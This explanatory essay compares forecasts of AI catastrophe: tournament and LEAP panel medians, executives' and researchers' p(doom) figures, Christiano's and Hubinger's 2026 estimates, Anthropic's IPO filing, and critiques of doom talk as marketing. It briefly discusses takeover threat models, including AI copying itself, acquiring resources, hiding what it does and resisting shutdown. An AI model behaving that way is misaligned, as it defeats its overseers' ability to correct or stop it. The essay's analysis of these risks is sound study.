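Rosenberg and colleagues take these results as moderate evidence that poor engagement isn't the main cause of the disagreement, since both camps could summarise each other's arguments well. That seems right for these 22 people, but the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm, well-developed views may be the hardest to persuade. The results are weaker evidence of how eight weeks of study would affect an ordinary researcher who gave an estimate of 5% in a survey.

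The definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. Some skeptics thought AI could kill many people but would have difficulty killing everyone, especially those in remote places. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, still far below the worried participants' 32%.

### How much could events by 2030 settle?

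The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth. The organisers scored each question by how much its answer would change people's estimates on average, so an event that would change them a lot but almost certainly won't happen scored poorly.

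The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics said they would worry more if that happened, because they trust demonstrations over theory. The worried camp would worry somewhat less if it didn't, because AI would have advanced for years without showing the abilities they fear. For a typical pair, one from each camp, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

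This sounds like a dismal result, but part of the reason is mathematical. Someone's estimate today is already an average over the possible answers to the question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a worried participant at 25%, who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two outcomes average out to the starting point:

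0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

In their matching example, a skeptic who starts at 1% moves to 3.37% if the event happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. Suppose both examples concern the same event. The gap between the two people then falls from 24 points to less than 3 if the event happens, and grows to more than 29 if it doesn't. Weighted by the probabilities of those outcomes, 20% and 80%, the average gap is still 24 points.

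In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning the outcome to bring their views closer on average, however much each outcome would move them. So the 5% is a poor guide to how far the camps would move if METR actually found such abilities, which might be a long way. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle much, because otherwise they would already disagree less.

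The camps also worried about different things. The most useful questions for the worried camp were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, a large part of the public debate, were of little use to either camp. In each camp, one of the most useful questions was whether members' peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect their peers to react to real news, but it could also be conformity.

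### Timescale and the burden of proof

The skeptics and the worried camp both thought that AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% and 88%, respectively). But they expected very different things to follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

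The skeptics expect centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that runs the world. Some argued that machines would also need strong physical abilities, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. The worried camp expects a much shorter gap. It also sees a higher chance that AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and it expects a weaker response from society.

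The two camps' estimates are much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30%, and the worried participants' 40%, for the chance that AI leads to at least one of a list of very bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. If the risk stays constant, 30% over a thousand years is about 3.5% a century, so the skeptics don't consider the danger absurd. One of them said that a 1% risk was high. However, the estimates are closer because the list of outcomes is much wider as well as the period longer, so they don't mean that the skeptics accept the other side's case and just expect the catastrophe later.

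The participants' different dates reflect a disagreement about what to assume without good evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups can cite history, and the answer depends heavily on which history they choose. The comparison with other species can at least be checked, and one worried participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

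The worried camp also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that worried forecasters have to rely on such arguments. Nobody has ever built an AI far more capable than humans, so skeptics can point to the historical record, while worried forecasters have to explain why the future will depart from it. Another commenter accepted this but thought that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when they are unavoidable, and that an argument probably isn't strong enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

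The worried participants don't agree that the burden of proof is theirs. When they summarised their own position, their first point was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. On that view, the skeptics have to make the long argument, explaining how each of those things will go right. The skeptics' summary of the worried camp's position left this point out. The disagreement over the burden of proof looks like the hardest of the two camps' differences to resolve, because it determines how each will interpret any new evidence that falls short of a disaster. Superforecasters' track records don't settle it, because those records cover short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics.

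### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Institute's current panel is much larger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The ninth round, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI catastrophe of the same size. Forecasters gave separate answers for the slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

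| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters' risk estimates are five times as high with rapid progress over the longer periods, and more than twelve times as high up to 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason is that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected that smaller accidents would first serve as warnings and lead to protective rules.

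LEAP's 10% estimate under rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI experts in the XPT gave for a similar event without assuming any rate of progress. This is probably because LEAP surveyed different people, since four years of fast AI progress are unlikely to have made experts less worried. If so, the choice of experts affects the estimate about as much as the choice of scenario.

Wave 9 also included a question about the much smaller harm event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters thus gave a higher estimate than experts, whereas in the XPT they had given a lower one for extinction. Their low extinction estimates therefore can't simply come from a habit of dismissing AI.

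Experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if such an event ever happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the median expert's 62% chance that the event happens at all gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents.

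Some of Wave 9's questions covered serious losses other than deaths. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. The forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

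Forecasts of harm also depend on what governments do. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was close enough to show how quickly such forecasts can become outdated.

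### From two scenarios to one figure

The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is, and readers can put in their own odds. The rule for combining them is the law of total probability. With only two scenarios,

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow),

where the vertical bar means "assuming". For 2100, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The table does the same for other odds.

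| Reader's chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
| 75% | 0.77% | 4% | 8% |

LEAP also has a moderate scenario, but the Institute's summary gives no catastrophe figure for it. The table uses the slow scenario's figure instead, so these totals are on the low side.

Arguments about timelines affect these totals less than arguments about what happens once very capable AI exists. Under LEAP's medians, the total risk by 2100 stays at or below 10% however likely someone thinks rapid progress is, and raising that probability from 10% to 75% less than triples the risk. To reach the 25% that the median attendee of the 2026 safety summit gave for extinction or disempowerment, someone would have to think rapid progress far more dangerous than the median LEAP expert does,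 or count futures in which people lose control without dying in large numbers.

The calculation is exact for one person's beliefs but only rough for a group's medians. For example, three forecasters might all see no risk without rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens, for a total risk of 5%. The second gives 20% and 40%, for a total of 8%, and the third gives 10% and 2%, for a total of 0.2%. Their median total is 5%. But the median chance of rapid progress (20%) and the median risk given rapid progress (10%) come from different forecasters, and their product is only 2%.

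Calculating each person's total before taking the median avoids this. The Forecasting Research Institute did so when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk in Wave 9. Doing the same for the overall risk would require each respondent's own probabilities for the scenarios, but LEAP ran into a problem with those probabilities.

### Guesses about votes, reported as probabilities

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's own members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed that the panel had therefore never given a probability of rapid progress. titotal wrote about the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and discussed it with the Institute.

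A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" isn't a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The two numbers match on average if the whole panel would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody would otherwise. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The best prediction of the vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

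Nobody can correct for this afterwards, because it is unclear which question each respondent answered. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages and did not end with a reminder of what respondents were predicting. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. titotal thinks many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report would be right about them by accident.

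The Institute changed the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, defended the question. He argued that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened, whereas votes can be counted. He added that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings had other support. Both points are fair. The Institute could easily accommodate them by following titotal's suggestion and asking forecasters for their own probability as well as a prediction that can be scored.

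The error doesn't affect Wave 9's catastrophe medians, which are probabilities, but it does affect any attempt to combine them. Using the 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress as weights gives an overall risk of 4% to 8% by 2100, but that range holds only if most respondents gave the probability of each scenario, which they weren't asked for. Readers would do better to weight the medians by their own odds for each scenario.

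Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. People who expect less than that still had to treat "slow" as the closest match. But some respondents told the organisers that AI had already reached the slow scenario when they took the survey. If forecasters read the same description so differently, some of the spread in their risk estimates will come from how they read it.

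### Percentages and odds

Very small probabilities pose the biggest measurement problem. In an experiment, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who saw examples of rare events, such as lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

Neither figure seems to reflect careful thought. The higher one is five times the superforecasters' median of 1% for the same event. The lower one implies that human extinction from any cause is about 50 times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning. Most people probably picked a number that looked small in the format they were given, and "1 in X" suggests a number in the thousands or millions.

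The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples shown beside it. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One proposed separating the effects by showing one group percentages with examples of rare events and another group "1 in X" odds with examples of common events. The group with the lower estimates would show whether the rare examples or the odds format had more effect.

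It also matters whether experts would react the same way. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's forecasters, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still drastically change the experts' figures. Both could be right. A superforecaster who enters one in a trillion clearly isn't limiting their answers to between 1% and 99%. But the XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which could have drawn unsure participants towards similar figures.

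Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. This problem should matter most for figures like LEAP's 0.08% or the superforecasters' 0.0001%, and least for the 62% chance of a harm event, since people have practice with probabilities of that size. The Institute has since begun testing within LEAP how question format affects forecasts.

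## What have executives and leading researchers said?

The most quoted figures for AI catastrophe come from named people, whereas forecasting panels report the median estimate of anonymous members. Most of the quoted figures were first given as remarks in interviews. Journalists later collected them into lists of p(doom) values, usually leaving out when the person made the estimate, what event it referred to and by when the event would happen. Those details change what several of the numbers mean.

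### Heads of companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on The Logan Bartlett Show podcast in October 2023 that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His estimate included misuse of AI by people and states as well as systems escaping control. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a remark which Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He gave no deadline either time, and neither description requires human extinction, so his 25% doesn't mean that he is more worried than Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction alone at more than 10%.

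Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Lists of p(doom) values show Musk's and Hinton's estimates separately, but the two aren't independent, because Musk based his partly on Hinton's.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, usually describes the danger in words rather than numbers. In a January 2023 interview, he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". More recently, he told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

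Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declines to put a number on the risk. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a number would imply precision that nobody has, although he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told Fridman a month earlier that the underlying risk was pretty high, but he was optimistic because he expected people to work harder to prevent a disaster as it came to look more likely. That optimism would be misplaced if everyone shared it and worked less hard at prevention as a result.

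Other company heads downplay the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2017 that talk of doomsday was "pretty irresponsible", but in a 2025 letter about his plans for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), he accepted that it would raise new safety concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, complained in January 2026 that respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories.

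Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, dismisses the danger more bluntly than either. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea that AI is an existential threat was "complete B.S.". Axios quotes him as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison sets only a loose upper limit on the risk, because someone who gave a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance could agree with it and still give AI doom a 1% chance.

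### Researchers

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Earlier that year he had said that, from his own reading of the arguments, he put the existential threat above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure in public because other informed people were less worried. His public figure therefore already partly reflects other experts' views, and averaging it with their estimates gives those views extra weight.

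Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. He has since argued that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, has published the most detailed set of figures. In an April 2023 post, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the development of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, another 9% for extinction by other routes and 15% for other lasting damage.

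The highest estimate comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. He has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. He also argued that doom was nearly certain on Fridman's podcast in June 2024, but he was describing what superintelligent systems would eventually do and gave no near-term date.

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They campaign for governments to forbid this, so they must think it possible that nobody will build it. Their overall p(doom) therefore depends on how likely they think a ban is, which readers can't tell from the title.

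| Speaker | Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | None | 10–25% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Musk | February 2025 | Annihilation | None | 20% |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | "Doom", undefined | None | Non-zero |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
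| Bengio | July 2023 | Catastrophic outcome | None | About 20% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
| Yampolskiy | June 2024 | Superintelligence destroys civilisation | Eventually | Near certainty |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None | Near certainty |

Hinton's estimate is the only one in the table with a fixed time frame, so it is the only one a reader can convert into a yearly risk.

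### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures, but LeCun, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang did not.

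The sentence gave no probability, deadline or policy, which helps explain why so many people signed it. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign sincerely, because even 1% would justify the comparison with pandemics. The signatures do show that, more than three years before the uproar of September 2026, three heads of leading AI companies were willing to sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

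### September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. He wrote that "extreme caution" was needed now. According to CBS News, he also argued that an AI system could become very dangerous if it surpassed people at enough things, even if it didn't match them at everything.

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his claim that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit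 more fear in private. Coxon gave no probability. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The next day, Hubinger posted his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Some people misquoted the figure. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarises it as "over 10% this decade", which shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four and more than doubles the implied yearly risk. The mistake is easy to make because Coxon's posts did refer to the end of the decade.

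Christiano (2026), who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its safety committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote, he estimated the probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called these numbers subjective beliefs that roughly convey how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

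Christiano's two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over all three, the second and third years must average almost 6% each. He is also estimating a different event from Hubinger's, since people could survive a loss of control. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligence, but he didn't estimate how likely those deaths would be.

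Hinton responded that 10% within a decade is not an "unreasonable estimate", according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. His own 2024 estimate of 10% to 20% over 30 years is a little lower, at between 3% and 7% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. He may have become more worried since then, he may expect most of the danger to come early, or he may have meant only that a sensible person could hold Hubinger's view. Antena 3 also reports that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term.

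paddo reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk echoed the call for a coordinated slowdown, while paddo describes the essay as a plan to keep building.

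It is unclear how many of Coxon and Hubinger's colleagues agree with them. paddo reports that people who had worked with Coxon called his posts "broadly accurate". In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, according to CBS News. People could have signed it without having a p(doom), or only because they feared cyberattacks.

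Palisade Research's twelve interviews with lab staff give more detailed accounts, but from far fewer people. A headline on the Czech site SMARTmania reported one former researcher's view that there is a chance of human extinction. Almost all the forecasters in the 2022 tournament would agree with that view, including those who put the chance at one in a million.

### Christiano's estimates in November

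Christiano returned to the subject in November, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals effectively decide what happens in the world and anyone who tries to stop them is practically powerless. He saw a significant risk of this within six to twelve months and a high risk within a few years.

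News reports turned parts of the lecture into stronger claims. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports that this will become true "in a matter of months", but the sentence he quotes sets no deadline, so it covers the rest of their lives. The claim could also be true even if most of them died of something else. In rich countries, the leading causes of death, heart disease and cancer, each account for between a fifth and a third of deaths, so a lifetime risk of about a third would be enough to put AI first.

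Christiano also compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* adds that he meant the next three years. Christiano doesn't expect OpenAI and its rivals to go that fast. Wilkins omits this from his opening line, which presents a coin toss as perhaps the best odds we have over the next year or so.

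A third figure may not be Christiano's. Wilkins quotes him as giving a 20% chance that within a year people will be unable to live normally because they are "dead or enslaved" or suffering collateral damage. Webtekno attributes the same estimate to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and lists the release of biological weapons and major wars among the side effects he had in mind. Webtekno's version seems more likely, because it reports the two men's views separately and because 20% is five times the single-year estimate Christiano had published two months earlier. The 20% estimate shouldn't be attributed to either man until someone finds the original remark.

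On 16 November Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats this as an estimate of about 10%, which would be two and a half times the 4% Christiano gave in September. However, Christiano may only have meant to give the order of magnitude. In that case his estimate could still have been 4%, which is four times 1% but within a factor of two and a half of 10%.

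Even so, his view had probably shifted somewhat. Constantin reports that he cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless the industry slows down. Throughout the interview, he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

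### How Anthropic can call the risk low

Hubinger's figure is also a personal estimate, as Financial Express points out. Anthropic's official assessments are much less alarming. The company rates the risk from misalignment as "low", the same word Hubinger used for the risk from existing models.

The rating and his estimate are compatible because the rating covers models Anthropic has already built and can test, while his estimate covers everything any company might build over ten years, including systems that can improve themselves. Axios cites a similar judgment from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

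Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means a one in a thousand chance that a generation of models causes a catastrophe, and that a new generation arrives every six months. Over ten years, twenty generations would add up to a risk of about 2%. To get to more than 10%, Hubinger would have to expect later generations to be several times as dangerous as the present one.

Readers can't tell what probability a rating like "low" stands for or easily see that probability change. In its first report of this kind, on a model it released in 2025, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". If the company uses its terms consistently, its later change to "low" means its estimate has gone up, but outsiders can't tell whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Rating each finished model also provides little evidence about whether the next one will be safe, which is what worries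 Hubinger.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has since had to describe the danger to potential investors. In its public prospectus, or S-1, filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026, the company said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A draft that investors and reporters saw in September contained similar wording.

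Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that these risks arise if AI systems are misused, copied, turned into weapons or allowed to act with a high degree of autonomy. The last condition is not remote, since Anthropic's main products include agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

The risk section fills 93 of the document's 335 pages, but much of it covers lawsuits, stolen data and other problems that a technology company might have, so its length is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risk of extinction. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

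thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, finds that existential risk comes up only briefly. It argues that Anthropic plays the danger down considerably in order to sound like a normal company. It also identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

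Hubinger and Coxon worry about the same process. According to CBS News, the company acknowledges in the filing that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The filing warns investors of the same kind of danger the researchers describe, but gives no probability or date.

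OpenAI has published no comparable document. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead while safety concerns are growing, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Hubinger and the median LEAP expert

Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" is more than double the median LEAP expert's 5% for a global catastrophe by 2050 under rapid AI progress. The disagreement is larger than these figures alone indicate, because the experts' estimate covers 14 more years and includes catastrophes that could leave billions of people alive.

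The difference in time periods is the easier one to correct. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, while the experts' median was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If the increase of about four percentage points is spread evenly over those 20 years, a little over one point falls before September 2036, for a total of about 2.2%.

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, which suggests that a quarter of such catastrophes would kill everyone. Applying that share to the 2.2% estimate gives about a 0.5% chance of extinction.

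| | Median LEAP expert, rapid progress | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 | Above 10% for extinction within ten years |
| Same period | 2.2% for a catastrophe by September 2036 | Above 10% |
| Same period and event | About 0.5% for extinction by September 2036 | Above 10% |

On this estimate, Hubinger puts the risk at least 18 times as high as the median expert does. That factor is rough, because the four-to-one ratio comes from different experts in an earlier year and may not hold for a date as close as 2036. The factor must be at least two, though, because extinction by 2036 would count towards the experts' 5%. It would be as low as two only if all the risk came in the first ten years and every catastrophe killed everyone.

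In one respect, the comparison also understates the gap between the two estimates, because the LEAP figure assumes rapid progress and Hubinger's does not. If someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats every other outcome as slow progress, the LEAP medians imply a catastrophe risk of about 0.8% by September 2036. A quarter of that is 0.2%, which is one-fiftieth of Hubinger's 10% minimum.

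The gap is partly due to comparing one person with the median of a group. Hubinger became famous because his number was alarming, and some LEAP experts surely gave high answers that the median doesn't show. But expecting faster progress up to 2030 can't be the only way he differs from the median expert, because in LEAP's rapid scenario AI already matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then. He must either expect AI to go well beyond that level by 2036 or give AI at that level a far higher chance of killing everyone than the median expert does.

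## How much weight should a warning from inside the industry carry?

Evan Hubinger's estimate is far above the median forecaster's, so readers have to decide whether his job makes him more or less believable. He works with AI systems before the public can, which is a reason to listen to him. But he also works for a company that sells those systems and listed its shares in November 2026, and many critics think that alarming talk helps sales.

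### How a warning could pay

The most common complaint is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a company with a huge valuation has to be selling something hugely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. A technology that could do that also sounds capable of routine office work. He thinks the danger may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he says the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends them to.

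Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress investors.

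These critics can point to OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI later released the model anyway, and according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the only result was more curiosity about what the company was building. The article adds that psychologists have known since the 1940s that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience.

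A reputation for worrying about safety can also attract staff. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the uproar of September 2026, had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic was known for its safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, suspects the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. When Dario Amodei proposed that the industry pace its development, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. If they don't, he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*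 (2026) explains how such a bid could work. Amodei wants Congress to require outside audits, which a large company can easily afford but a startup can't, because they cost about the same for any company. His essay doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more if its products did more harm. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, adds that Anthropic casts suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with its own.

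Other critics care less about the speakers' motives than about what the public hears. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Seymour makes the same complaint, pointing to damage that AI is already doing.

### Where these explanations fit badly

If talk of extinction were good for business, more companies would engage in it, but most heads of the largest technology companies have dismissed or played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have complained about doomsday talk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in AI. A critic could plausibly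 answer that established companies want to reassure their customers, while young ones need to attract attention. But the theory would then explain the warnings of only a few companies, and Anthropic already gets plenty of attention.

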